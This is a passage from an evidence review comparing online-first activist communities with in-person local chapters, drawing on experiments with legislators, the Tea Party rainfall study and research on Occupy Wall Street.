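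The calculation assumes that the ratio stays at 47 as the numbers grow, and it may not. Chen and colleagues matched 47 online senders to one visitor, not 940 to 20. Officials might instead discount online messages by a fixed amount, however many people send them. If that discount equaled the influence of 46 senders, 66 online messages would match 20 visits.

The 47-to-1 figure also does not show that an email to a senator is worth a forty-seventh of a visit. The officials said how they would react to invented messages, and nobody observed what they did with real ones. They worked in local government, where a councillor may know some of the people who write. The online messages came through social media, which congressional offices seldom logged even when they logged every email.

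Congressional staff describe a milder version of the same ranking. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on messaging campaigns, summarises a 2011 survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Staff gave the most weight to visits from constituents, followed by individually written messages, lobbyists and form messages, though most said even form messages had some influence. Whether an individual message came by post, email or phone made little difference. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staff said personalised emails influenced the lawmakers they worked for. Few staff would want to say that their boss ignores constituents, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

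Sending more messages may not help much either. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that a large volume of mail used to show that people cared about an issue because it was expensive to produce, but no longer does now that one more email costs almost nothing. In its survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The paper proposes that legislators now go by whether they trust the source. The survey result conflicts with the 47-to-1 estimate, in which more senders did make up for a cheap channel. Both surveys relied on hypothetical questions, so they cannot settle which is right.

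Officials may consider more than the effort a message took. Schiff (2026), in *Disagreement driven disengagement?*, surveyed local policymakers and the public and found some evidence that officials are more willing to respond through a channel if they think their own supporters use it. In experiments that Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, describes in MSUToday's *Ask the expert*, officials rated an invented constituent who opposed their view as less knowledgeable than one who shared it. In a study by Bergan and two colleagues, officials thought more highly of the writer's understanding when the email cited research, which a campaign can do without asking anyone to travel.

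### Experiments on real votes

Bergan also ran the two best-known tests of whether constituents' messages change what legislators do. In New Hampshire, a coalition called Clean Air Works was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. According to 50CAN, Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group. The coalition used its email software to send supporters' messages only to the treatment group. The emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, legislators in the treatment group received only about three emails each on average.

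Three emails may have such a large effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may not hear from many of them. The estimate is imprecise, though. If the two groups had 60 legislators each and opinion was about evenly split, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more in either direction about one time in twenty. Statistical adjustments can reduce this uncertainty, but the true effect could still be a good deal smaller than 20 points, or larger.

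The second experiment used phone calls. In 2011, a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill, named after a teenager who had killed himself after an assault, that would require schools to have an anti-bullying policy. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) randomly assigned all 148 state legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote for it. The firm then immediately connected those who agreed to the legislator's office.

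Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the anti-bullying bill. Higher call targets did not produce a larger effect, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference between 22 calls and 65. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little about most issues that a handful of calls is enough. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known or polarising issues, where legislators have already heard from many people and their party has a position. Bullying was neither very prominent nor clearly partisan, although some Republicans opposed the bill because they thought it would promote gay rights.

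These results suggest that contact can influence lawmakers even when it takes little effort. The New Hampshire emails were easy to send, and the Michigan callers did not even have to look up a number. The results also weaken the case for both online communities and in-person chapters, because the Michigan callers did not need to belong to either. The consultants recruited them by phone and asked them to make one call. For this, the campaign needed a list of each legislator's constituents and someone who knew when the vote was.

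If the first few contacts also matter most elsewhere, groups whose supporters are spread out have an advantage. An online-first community with 10,000 members distributed evenly across the United States has about 23 in each House district. If the same 10,000 people belonged to 50 local chapters of 200, most districts would have no members who could call their representative, but lawmakers near a chapter could hear from its members many times. Chapters would be better if lawmakers need to see the same people month after month. Neither of Bergan's experiments tested this, because both campaigns were brief.

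A congressional district had around 650,000 people in 2008, more than 200 times as many as a New Hampshire legislator represents, so a campaign on the same scale per resident would need about 650 emails for each member instead of three. *Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote would take about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. Two experiments on one policy each are limited evidence for such a model, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on votes in Congress.

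Evidence from outside these experiments supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. Jeff Smith, a political scientist and former Missouri state senator, analysed the correspondence of six Missouri legislators. A bill that nobody had written to oppose had a predicted 82% chance of passing, while one that had drawn 17 opposing contacts was almost certain to fail. Donations from interest groups made no difference. But people don't choose bills to write about at random, and a bill that is already controversial will attract more opponents. Smith also recalls spending 20 minutes in debate with a senator who was filibustering a bill on midwifery, and returning to nearly 100 angry emails from constituents. The midwives eventually won by producing hundreds of personal contacts with each legislator, without spending money on politics. Motorcyclists who wanted to ride without helmets won the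 same way.

The Conversation's *Does citizen activism really affect the actions of elected officials?* reports a similar pattern in House votes on the Affordable Care Act. Members' votes matched activists' views better than non-activists' views, especially when the activists belonged to the member's own party. This may be because those activists held views closer to their party's, and the pattern did not appear for the other three issues in the study.

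In a New Mexico experiment, Butler and Nickerson sent legislators reports of their constituents' opinions, and some legislators changed their votes. The constituents had only answered a survey, so the legislators learned what people wanted but not how much effort they would make to get it. Some of the effect of emails and calls may likewise come from the information they carry, which would explain why three emails could be enough. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) reanalyzes the experiment and considers whether legislators who received a report may have told others about it. If Bergan's legislators also talked to each other, some of the influence would have reached the control group, and the measured difference would be too small.

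None of these experiments involved sustained organising. The closest tests are trials of local campaigns against underage drinking, which 50CAN also describes. In a randomised trial involving 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents, of whom 141 met monthly to lead the work. The campaigns changed the practices of police, alcohol sellers and event sponsors. A later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma reported an 18-point fall in alcohol sales to young-looking buyers. These trials are good evidence that face-to-face organising can change local institutions, but they don't show that chapters do better than online groups. The comparison communities had no online campaign, and persuading shopkeepers and the local police is different from persuading a legislature.

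### Who gets a meeting or a hearing

Group members who want to meet a lawmaker need an appointment, and staff decide who gets one. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members that was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, CREDO used email to recruit around a dozen members who had given money to political campaigns. It then emailed the representative's scheduler to request a half-hour meeting, in person or by phone. CREDO described the members as "local campaign donors" in emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in emails to the other 127.

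About 48% of the offices that heard about donors offered some kind of meeting, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The donors got much better meetings:

| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |

The first row compares three offices out of 127 with five out of 64, and a gap that large had about a 7% probability of occurring by chance. The other two differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. The emails did not claim that anyone had given to that representative, so merely being known as a donor seems to have helped.

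The experiment also shows that a group can recruit people online and have them meet staff. CREDO found its volunteers by email, sent each office at most two requests, and still got meetings with more than four offices in ten. Most of those meetings were with junior or local staff, and some may have been by phone. Ordinary constituents got to talk with the lawmaker about one time in forty, although campaigners often have that kind of conversation in mind when they say that a visit has more influence than an email.

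In an earlier laboratory experiment, which 50CAN describes, 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled a mock diary from a set of requests. They favoured constituents and showed no detectable preference for political action committees, which collect and spend money on campaigns. In the CREDO experiment, real offices gave donors better access. The results don't strictly conflict, because an individual donor isn't a committee, but the contrast is a good reason to be cautious about what officials tell researchers they would do, including the local officials' answers behind the 47-to-1 estimate.

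Getting a meeting doesn't guarantee influence. Only nine representatives agreed to co-sponsor the chemical bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures and detected no effect on legislators' policy positions. But the lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, and lobbyists usually say that relationships take years to produce results. If they are right, a chapter whose members see the same district staff several times a year has an advantage that a study of one or two meetings doesn't measure.

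Committee hearings are harder still to get into, because legislators choose the witnesses. *It Takes More Than Mass Protests to Drive Change* (Waikar, 2019) describes a study by Sarah Soule of Stanford and Scott Ganz of Georgia Tech, who examined every House hearing on species and forest protection from 1988 to 2014. They found that environmental advocacy groups had more influence than other interest groups in the later stages of policymaking, apparently because legislators valued their expertise and saw them as legitimate. Soule thinks protests can help put an issue on the agenda, but that somebody has to be present when legislators work out what the law will say.

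The witnesses at one such hearing came from organisations like the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund International. Neither a chapter nor an online-first community automatically has that kind of expertise, though either could hire it. Since legislators invited these groups, they may have picked ones whose advice they already meant to follow. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about who takes part in drafting than about whether testimony changes the result.

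### Letters written by machines

Staff have given individually written emails more weight than form emails partly because they took more effort to write. With a language model, a supporter can now produce a letter that sounds personal in little more time than it takes to sign a form email.

Machine-written mail creates two problems for a lawmaker's office. One is fraud, as with the fake comments that flooded the American government's consultation on net neutrality in 2017. Staff can sometimes catch this by checking names and addresses or contacting the supposed sender. The other is that a personal letter no longer implies effort, even when the sender is a real constituent who agrees with every word. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, already offers supporters an email builder for customisable form letters, and a language model can make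 each letter unique. Checking addresses doesn't help with this second problem, because the senders are genuine.

The effect of machine-written letters depends on why messages influence legislators. If legislators mainly want to know what constituents think, as the New Mexico experiment suggests, a machine-written letter from a real constituent is still useful to them. If they value a personal letter as evidence of effort, they will probably start to discount it much as they discount form emails, and give more weight to visits or to groups they already trust. The survey of state legislators found that sending more messages had stopped helping even before language models could write a convincing letter.

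## Tea Party local groups, 2009 to 2014

The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, recruited people through television and the internet, and its members then met in person. Researchers have followed its local groups from the first rallies in 2009 until most had closed, whereas the experiments on legislators' votes each lasted a few weeks.

On 19 February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, complained on air that the Obama administration's plan to help people with their mortgages would reward "losers", and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". Fox News and conservative talk radio gave the clip weeks of attention, according to *The Tea Party Movement and the Geography of Collective Action* (Cho, Gimpel and Shaw, 2012). Three days before the broadcast, a single activist in Seattle had already organised a protest against the government's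 economic stimulus that drew about 100 people.

National advocacy groups then helped viewers organize protests. Rafail and McCarthy (2023), in *The Tea Party*, describe a coalition of conservative groups, including Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, that had tried several times to start a mass movement and failed. The coalition held about 20 protests in February and set up a website where strangers could plan a rally in their own town for 15 April, the deadline for filing federal income tax. At least 1,022 rallies took place that day.

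Most local chapters formed after the rallies. Most of the activists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed for their 2011 book *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* first got involved on Tax Day 2009. The organisers who launched local groups often hadn't known each other before they met at a rally or another protest. By the end of 2009 at least 743 local groups existed. A typical founder had therefore learned of a rally from television or the web, met like-minded strangers there and started holding meetings with them.

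The groups kept using the internet to advertise their meetings. Cho and colleagues found 5,990 Tea Party meetings between June and election day in 2010, using listings on Meetup, a site for arranging local gatherings, and on the website of Tea Party Patriots, a national group. More than 600 groups used Meetup, with about 76,000 listed members in total. The listings don't show how many people came, and some people were probably on several lists, so the membership count, like that of the Save Darfur page, is a poor measure of how much people did.

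In the summer of 2009, activists also disrupted politicians' town hall meetings on health care to oppose the reform that the Obama administration was drafting. Staff find this kind of contact with legislators hard to filter, because nobody needs an appointment and the lawmaker has to listen in person, in front of an audience. The disruptions may have made some members more nervous about voting for the health care law, but Congress still passed it in March 2010.

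### Using rain to measure the effect of a rally

Large Tea Party rallies were more likely in conservative places, which elect Republicans anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as an instrument to separate the rallies' effect from local opinion, much as the study of VK used Durov's fellow students. The rallies were tied to Tax Day, so organisers could not wait for better weather.

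"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" counts a county as rainy if it had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on 15 April 2009, the day of the rallies. Of the 2,758 counties studied, 588 were rainy. Because places where it often rains may differ politically from drier places, the study uses weather records from 1980 to 2008 to compare counties with a similar chance of rain in April. It also adjusts for population, income, unemployment, race and past election results. After similar adjustments, rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, as one would expect if the rain was unrelated to politics.

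Attendance figures came from the movement, the statistician Nate Silver and a think tank, which recorded rallies in 542 counties. Averaging the three estimates for each county gives a national total of about 440,000 protesters, and using the highest gives about 810,000. Based on the averages, 0.16% of the population protested in a typical county, and rain reduced that share by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.

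In the November 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties where the rally had been dry. Those counties also had 0.082 points more protesters, so an increase of 0.1 points in protesters corresponds to about 1.9 points more of the vote. Republicans gained about 12 votes for each extra protester, while the Democratic vote hardly changed, so the gain seems to have come mainly from higher turnout among people who favoured Republicans.

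Suppose a congressional district has 650,000 people and, with its rally attendance unchanged, would cast 97,000 Republican votes and 83,000 Democratic votes, which is close to the average in the study. If another 0.1% of the population, or 650 people, attended the rally, the Republican candidate would gain 7,800 votes at 12 votes per extra attendee, raising the Republican share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The Republican wins this seat either way, but in a district where the Democrat would otherwise have won by 5,000 votes, the same gain would make the Democrat lose by 2,800.

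The estimate of 12 votes per protester has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21, so the 650 protesters could have added anywhere from 2,800 to 13,500 votes. Madestam and colleagues also estimated that the rallies produced between 3.2 and 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide, or about seven per protester rather than 12. The Republican lead in the counties they studied was around six million votes. Even the lower estimate would mean that one day of rallies accounted for about half of that lead, at a time when unemployment was high and the president's party was likely to lose seats anyway. It is safer to conclude that the rallies helped Republicans than to rely on the estimated size of the effect.

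The rallies also seem to have affected lawmakers already in office. The American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they take its side on votes it selects each year. Members from districts with dry weather for the rally scored about 2 to 3 points higher in 2009 and 3 to 4 points higher in 2010, when the difference amounted to roughly one extra conservative vote out of 24. For comparison, the average Democrat and Republican were about 85 points apart. Some of the bills would have passed or failed without the extra votes.

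Democratic members, but not Republicans, were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election if the weather had been good for the rally. Only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the analysis retired, though, so two or three people's decisions could have changed that estimate a lot.

### Why the effect lasted

Madestam and colleagues argue that their findings do not fit the theory of costly signalling, in which politicians learn what voters want from the crowds at rallies. A small wet rally and a large dry one may come from districts with the same opinions, and a sensible representative would allow for the weather. If anything, people who protest against taxes in the rain have shown that they care more.

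The difference between rainy and dry districts was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009. If it arose because politicians failed to allow for the weather, or never heard about small rallies that newspapers ignored, it would have shrunk as representatives of rainy districts learned more about their voters from polls, letters and later protests.

A survey of about 1,100 people in October 2010, a year and a half after the rallies, also suggests that the rallies changed opinions rather than merely revealing them. People in districts where the rally had been dry were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, a large difference given that only 12% of the whole sample did. People in the dry districts were also more likely to say they would vote.

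Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing people together, who then persuaded and recruited others nearby. The effects were local, which they say would be odd if people had been responding to national television. More people also kept organising in places where it had stayed dry for the 2009 rallies. Five national Tea Party groups ran websites where activists, mostly leaders of local chapters, could post profiles, and by 2010 dry counties had about 13% more of these profiles per person. In a district of 650,000 people, that is about 50 extra organisers, compared with an average of around 380. Dry weather in 2009 also made the next year's Tax Day rallies larger.

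Nobody recorded these conversations between neighbours, so the case for personal interaction rests on ruling out other explanations. Madestam and colleagues accept that their data can't separate persuasion from two other possibilities. A rally held in dry weather may have left behind a stronger organisation that could support or threaten candidates, or people who had protested once may have made a habit of protesting. Habit alone could not produce 12 votes per protester, but it could explain part of the larger crowds in 2010.

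Rafail and McCarthy provide some evidence that the organisation mattered. In the 2010 Republican primaries, where party supporters choose their candidate, more candidates ran in districts that had seen more Tea Party protests, but the number of protests did not predict who won. The number of local groups in a district predicted who won, but not how many ran. Nothing like rainfall varied the number of groups at random, so groups may have formed in places where Tea Party candidates were already going to do well. The results still fit the idea that a rally can encourage someone to stand, while a campaign needs people who will keep turning up until the vote.

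The rainfall study compares large rallies with small ones, not chapters with online-first communities, and people organised both kinds of rally through the same website. For this debate, the useful comparison is between two counties where similar numbers of people had heard about the rally but rain kept more of them at home in one county. In that comparison, meeting in person seems to have added something beyond hearing the message.

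### What else rain might have changed

All of this assumes that rain on 15 April affected the 2010 election only by changing how many people went to a rally. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has criticised studies that use weather in this way. Researchers have linked weather to many kinds of behaviour, and rain might have affected the outcome through any of them. If it did, the estimate of the protesters' influence includes effects they did not cause.

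Most such routes from one day's rain to an election 19 months later seem far-fetched. Few people would have changed their vote in November 2010 because they got wet or stayed in on a Wednesday in April 2009. But Madestam and colleagues mention two routes that involve the rallies themselves. Rain may have made a rally miserable for those who attended, so that they talked less and went home early. It may also have discouraged reporters. Local newspapers in dry areas published about one more article on the Tea Party that week than those in rainy areas, a gap equal to 20% to 25% of the usual amount, though there was no clear difference for most of the following year.

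Either route would make the figure of 12 votes per protester too high, because some of those votes would have come from the better mood or the extra coverage. The broader finding that a successful rally had lasting effects would still hold, since dry counties differed from rainy ones in November 2010 whatever the reason.

Chance is a more serious problem for that finding. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 588 rainy counties are far from 588 independent observations. If a few storms happened to cross areas that were about to turn against the Republicans for other reasons, the rain would seem to have reduced the party's vote. To see how easily this could happen, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on those days cannot have affected a rally in 2009, so any apparent effect is a coincidence.

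Only 1% of those days appeared to have as large an effect on attendance as the real one, counting effects in either direction. The figure was about 9% for both the Republican vote share and the 2010 scores of members of Congress, so random weather would produce each result, or a larger one, about one time in eleven. That is weaker evidence than most researchers would like. The evidence is stronger when all the outcomes are combined, because nearly all the effects were in the same direction, and only 2.9% of the other days matched that.

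Most of the results held up when the researchers left out each state in turn or counted only heavier rain. When they measured rain only at weather stations within ten miles of the centre of each county or district, the effects on political opinions and on the 2009 scores shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The effect of rain on attendance is very well supported, and its effect on later organising is fairly well supported. The effects on votes and on Congress are plausible but less certain.

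### How quickly the chapters closed

Rafail and McCarthy identified 3,587 local groups that were active between 2009 and 2014. More than 2,000 existed at the end of 2011, but only 274, about 8% of the total, showed any sign of activity by the end of 2014. If no new groups had started after 2011, that decline would have required about half of the remaining groups to close each year. Some new groups did start, so the actual closure rate was higher.

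Protests declined sooner than the groups did. The number of Tax Day rallies fell from 1,022 in 2009 to 674 in 2010 and 22 in 2014. Estimates differ on whether total attendance also fell in 2010. Rafail and McCarthy put attendance that year at over a million, which would be more than in 2009. Madestam and colleagues, who used a different source for 2010, found that it had fallen by more than half.

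By 2012 protests were rare, and the chapters were instead holding discussion meetings and book clubs and inviting speakers. Many activists had decided that protests did not work, some feared government repression, and journalists had lost interest. Lawmakers have little reason to notice a chapter that meets in person every month to discuss the constitution unless its members also write, visit or campaign. Moving indoors also made it harder to recruit, because most newcomers had found the movement through its public events.

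The decline was partly outside the chapters' control. Cho and colleagues found that Tea Party meetings in 2010 were concentrated in areas with many home foreclosures, and Rafail and McCarthy found that groups disappeared as the economic crisis eased. People who had joined because they were alarmed about the economy then had less reason to stay. An online community with the same grievance would probably have lost members too.

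National Tea Party groups provided websites and a model for a local group that anyone could copy, which is how thousands of chapters could form in two years. With rare exceptions, they provided no money or staff afterwards, and they did little to connect chapters with each other. When the one or two people who ran a chapter got tired, nobody from outside was likely to replace them. *Tea Party Supporters, Activists, and Mobilizing Structures* (2023), a later chapter of Rafail and McCarthy's book, argues that these thin structures were crucial to both the movement's rapid growth and its rapid decline.

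Local branches of older American associations usually belonged to state and national bodies with paid staff and common rules. Earlier research has found that groups in such federations tend to last longer. Tea Party chapters met face to face, as those branches did, but their lack of central direction made them more like the movements that Tufekci studied. Meeting in person did not give them a way to coordinate with other towns or to decide together on a new tactic when rallies stopped working.

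These figures are strong evidence against the idea that chapters last simply because their members know each other. They don't show that chapters are less durable than online groups, because Rafail and McCarthy did not track online groups over the same years. The count may also miss some surviving chapters, because the researchers relied heavily on material collected from the web. A chapter that stopped updating its page but kept meeting in person could look closed.

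Closing did not undo what the groups had already achieved. If the rainfall study is right, the most important effects came in the first 19 months, when the number of chapters was still rising. A group that lasts two years may be enough for a campaign about one election or one bill, but a campaign to monitor an agency's enforcement of a law for a decade would need a longer-lasting group.

### Money, staff and allies in the party

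Money did more to start the Tea Party than to keep its chapters going. Opponents called it "Astroturf", a fake grassroots movement that rich donors had paid for. Rafail and McCarthy conclude that this was partly true at the start, when well-funded groups wrote the message and built the website, and that local activists then took over. The rallies themselves raised little money. Good weather at the first rally increased donations to one national Tea Party fund over 2009 and 2010 by about a seventh of a cent per resident, or roughly $900 in a district of 650,000 people.

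Organisations with money and staff may also be better at using the internet, although people often describe it as a tool for those who have neither. Schradie (2014), in *This is (Not) What Democracy Looks Like*, studied all 34 North Carolina groups active on either side of a dispute over whether public employees should have collective bargaining rights. They included Tea Party groups, trade unions, a student group and the state Chamber of Commerce. Because Schradie included every group in the dispute, the study was not limited to movements famous for their use of social media.

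Schradie collected more than 60,000 tweets, Facebook posts and measurements of websites, and combined them into a score for each group based on how much it posted, whether its pages allowed others to take part and, on social media, how many people did. Conservative groups scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than progressive ones, and groups with more levels of decision-making scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than those with fewer. The largest difference was by social class, with groups of mainly middle- and upper-class members scoring 1.56 standard deviations above groups of mainly working-class members. Four of the five working-class groups had no Twitter account, and the five together produced one of the roughly 23,000 tweets in the analysis.

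Groups founded after the arrival of social media scored no higher than those founded before the web. A young membership did not seem necessary either, since most of the Tea Party members were elderly and their groups tended to score well. Less hierarchical groups were more likely to set up Facebook pages where anyone could post, but more people took part on the pages of hierarchical groups. An organisation with a clear chain of command can assign someone the necessary work of writing posts and answering comments.

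With only 34 groups, some of these explanations are hard to separate. All the working-class groups were on the left, so class may explain part of the difference between left and right. The state branch of Americans for Prosperity had the highest score and an unusually large staff. Without it, the number of staff no longer predicted the score. Schradie also measured online activity, not political pressure, and a union that rarely tweets may still be able to fill a hearing room.

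Even so, the study makes it harder to treat online organising and formal organisation as alternatives. In North Carolina, the groups that did the most online were often the ones that would have had the most influence without the internet. Any comparison between an online campaign and a chapter therefore needs to account for the money and staff each had, because a well-funded online campaign might beat a poor chapter simply by having more resources.

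The Tea Party also had allies in one of the two main parties, which most protest movements lack. Almost all its activists were Republicans, so they could vote in Republican primaries and threaten to replace a representative who compromised with the Democrats. Seventy-one Republican members of the House joined the Tea Party Caucus, which Representative Michele Bachmann of Minnesota helped to found in 2010. They were more conservative than other Republicans and took credit for slowing or blocking the Obama administration's plans, but they passed few major laws of their own. Chapters in areas represented by a caucus member were just as likely to disband as chapters elsewhere.

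The alliance worked best where the party already agreed with the movement. In 2017, with the caucus gone, a Republican Congress passed large tax cuts, which conservative donors had promoted for decades. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected them to add about $1.9 trillion to the national debt over ten years, even after allowing for extra economic growth. Tea Party activists had wanted lower taxes, but they had also demanded that the government stop spending money it did not have. By 2017, few local groups remained to punish Republicans for ignoring the second demand.

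## Occupy Wall Street, 2011 to 2012

Occupy Wall Street was a protest against economic inequality and the power of banks. It began in New York in September 2011 and spread to hundreds of cities within a month. Like the Tea Party, it grew quickly after the financial crisis, but its activists wanted little to do with political parties. The sociologist Manuel Castells described it as "born on the Internet", which is true of the original call to protest but not of most of the planning.

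In July 2011 the Canadian magazine Adbusters published an online call for a "Tahrir moment" in lower Manhattan on 17 September. The name referred to the Cairo square that Egyptian protesters had filled that winter. *Changing the Subject*, by Milkman, Luce and Lewis, reports that activists in New York already had similar plans, and that some had camped at City Hall in June to oppose budget cuts. From late July they met about once a week to decide how to take over a public space near Wall Street. They called these meetings general assemblies, and anyone could attend.

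The call seems to have reached activists who did not know each other, as Granovetter's theory would predict for a message that travels through weak ties. Marina Sitrin had worked with many New York groups and expected to see people she knew, but she recognised nobody when she arrived. The activists then spent several weeks planning face to face.

About 2,000 people occupied Zuccotti Park, a privately owned public square, on 17 September. The planners expected the police to clear it within a couple of days, but officers surrounded the park on the first night and did not clear it. A week later the police pepper-sprayed peaceful protesters, and on 1 October they arrested 700 people on the Brooklyn Bridge. Both incidents drew enormous media coverage. By mid-October people had held or planned demonstrations in 951 cities in 82 countries.

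### Who came and how they followed it

Milkman and her co-authors interviewed 25 core activists and surveyed a rally and march in New York on 1 May 2012. Interviewers approached every tenth person in their part of the crowd, and 729 people answered. Only 6% were at their first protest, while 42% had attended at least 30. Nearly half were active in another organisation working on the same issues.

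The march probably drew more veteran protesters than the park had. It took place almost six months after the police closed the camp, and trade unions and immigrant groups co-sponsored it. Several of the core activists remembered meeting many first-timers in the park, and the 6% figure leaves out anyone whose first protest was in the park. But only 11% of the marchers had first protested within the past year, so either Occupy had brought in few new people or most of them had stopped coming by May.

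The survey asked for people's main source of information about Occupy, not how they first heard of it, so it doesn't show what share of supporters Occupy recruited online. The internet was the most common answer at 35%, followed by friends at 24% and social media at 14%. The most active marchers relied more than the others on social media and friends. Most supporters also met in person, as 82% had visited Zuccotti Park and 64% had attended a general assembly. Occupy was therefore not really an online-first community. Its camps weren't much like chapters either, since anyone could join by walking in and most lasted only weeks.

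### How the occupations spread

Facebook helped people elsewhere copy the New York occupation. In *Occupy Online*, Caren and Gaby (2011) counted more than 400 Facebook pages for American occupations as of 17 October, with 153,056 people posting or commenting on them. Activists created most of the pages between 23 September and 5 October, usually to start an occupation in their own town. Until 28 September most newcomers posted first on the New York page, but after that two-thirds started on a local one. As with VK in Russia, people used a very large network to find others who lived nearby.

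Vasi and Suh studied 948 American cities in *Online Activities, Spatial Proximity, and the Diffusion of the Occupy Wall Street* (2016). By 15 November 2011, 208 of those cities had an occupation. On any given day, a city with a local Occupy page on Facebook was about 27 times as likely to start an occupation as an otherwise similar city without one. A Twitter account roughly doubled the chance, and a website made no clear difference. The median Facebook page opened on 3 October, 12 days before the median occupation began.

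People who have decided to occupy a square often open a page to announce it, so the 27 does not measure Facebook's influence. Vasi and Suh think that the pages and the occupations probably both reflect the presence of energetic activists. Cities with more universities for their size, or a history of progressive campaigns, were also more likely to have an occupation. Still, anyone could have opened a page for an occupation that never happened, yet there were only slightly more local pages than occupations, which is some evidence against the idea that online support replaces protest.

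Police action also helped Occupy spread early on. Suh, Vasi and Chang (2017) found in *How social media matter* that repression at earlier sites encouraged activists in other cities to open Facebook and Twitter accounts, which they then used to start new occupations.

Interest on Twitter faded quickly. *The Digital Evolution of Occupy Wall Street* (Conover, Ferrara and colleagues, 2013) tracked a main sample of 25,000 randomly chosen users who had tweeted about Occupy at least once. It covered 15 months, starting three months before the first protest. In the third week of the protests, more than 40% of those active on Twitter used an Occupy hashtag. In the last three months, fewer than 5% did. An attempt to reoccupy the old camps on 1 May 2012 revived the traffic for less than a week.

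Conover and colleagues conclude that Occupy attracted people who were already connected and interested in politics. Before the protests began, nearly 30% of the users' retweets involved someone else who later tweeted about Occupy. The evidence of earlier political interest is limited, because only about 7% of the active users were using one of the study's hashtags on American politics at any one time. That share had barely risen by the end of the study, so taking part online doesn't seem to have made people much more political. But the study would miss someone who stopped using the Occupy hashtag and joined a tenants' campaign. The camps had also closed by the end of the study, so the decline in tweeting about Occupy doesn't show that online supporters gave up sooner than those who had met in person.

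### Whether online ties led to riskier protest

*Collective Identification, High Risk Protest, and Social Media Use* (Cesare 2013), a master's thesis, used an online survey of Occupy supporters to test a version of Gladwell's claim about strong ties and risk. It counted a visit to a camp as risky protest. It compared people who had received news of Occupy through a given channel in the past day with people who never used that channel, adjusting for age, income, earlier activism and use of the other channels.

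Recent word of mouth was associated with about seven times the odds of having visited a camp, compared with 1.8 times for Twitter and 1.4 times for Facebook. For someone with an otherwise 50% chance of having visited, these odds correspond to a chance of 88% with word of mouth, 65% with Twitter and 59% with Facebook. Among people who had been to a camp, Twitter users tended to go more often, but Facebook users did not.

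This ranking fits Gladwell's argument, but people who visited a camp would also have heard about Occupy by word of mouth there, so the visits may have caused the conversations. A visit could also be just an hour of sightseeing. Living in a camp and being arrested are much better measures of risk. Of the marchers whom Milkman and colleagues surveyed, 10% had lived in a camp and 8% had been arrested at an Occupy protest. Marchers under 30 were more likely than older ones both to post about Occupy and to be arrested. This suggests that posting didn't replace taking risks, though young people may simply do more of both.

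### Newspapers, lawmakers and later campaigns

Occupy's clearest effect was on the news. Common Dreams (2012) reported that four large American newspapers used the phrase "income inequality" 8 to 15 times a month from June to September 2011, 44 times in October and 52 times in November. The count reached 64 in January 2012, when 13 of the stories were about President Obama's State of the Union address, and fell to 16 by March. The timing strongly suggests that Occupy contributed to the rise.

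Other counts suggest that some of the change lasted. In a larger news database, Milkman and her colleagues found that mentions fell after the evictions but stayed above their earlier level through 2012. Gaby and Caren (2016), in *The Rise of Inequality*, analysed 7,024 articles from eight newspapers and found that coverage of inequality had shifted towards subjects such as the minimum wage. They argue that a radical movement can prompt coverage but cannot control it once others join in. Think tanks, for example, had more influence on the discussion after Occupy than before.

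Lawmakers changed what they said more than what they enacted. In February 2012 the Senate Budget Committee held a hearing on inequality, and one witness wrote in Common Dreams (2012) that nobody seemed to remember the last time the committee had devoted a whole hearing to it. According to The Nation's *In Osawatomie, Obama Embraces New Populist Moment*, Senator Chuck Schumer of New York promised that Democrats would focus on income inequality "like a laser" in 2012. But few Democrats wanted to be seen with the protesters, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Occupy Wall Street as talking point* (2011).

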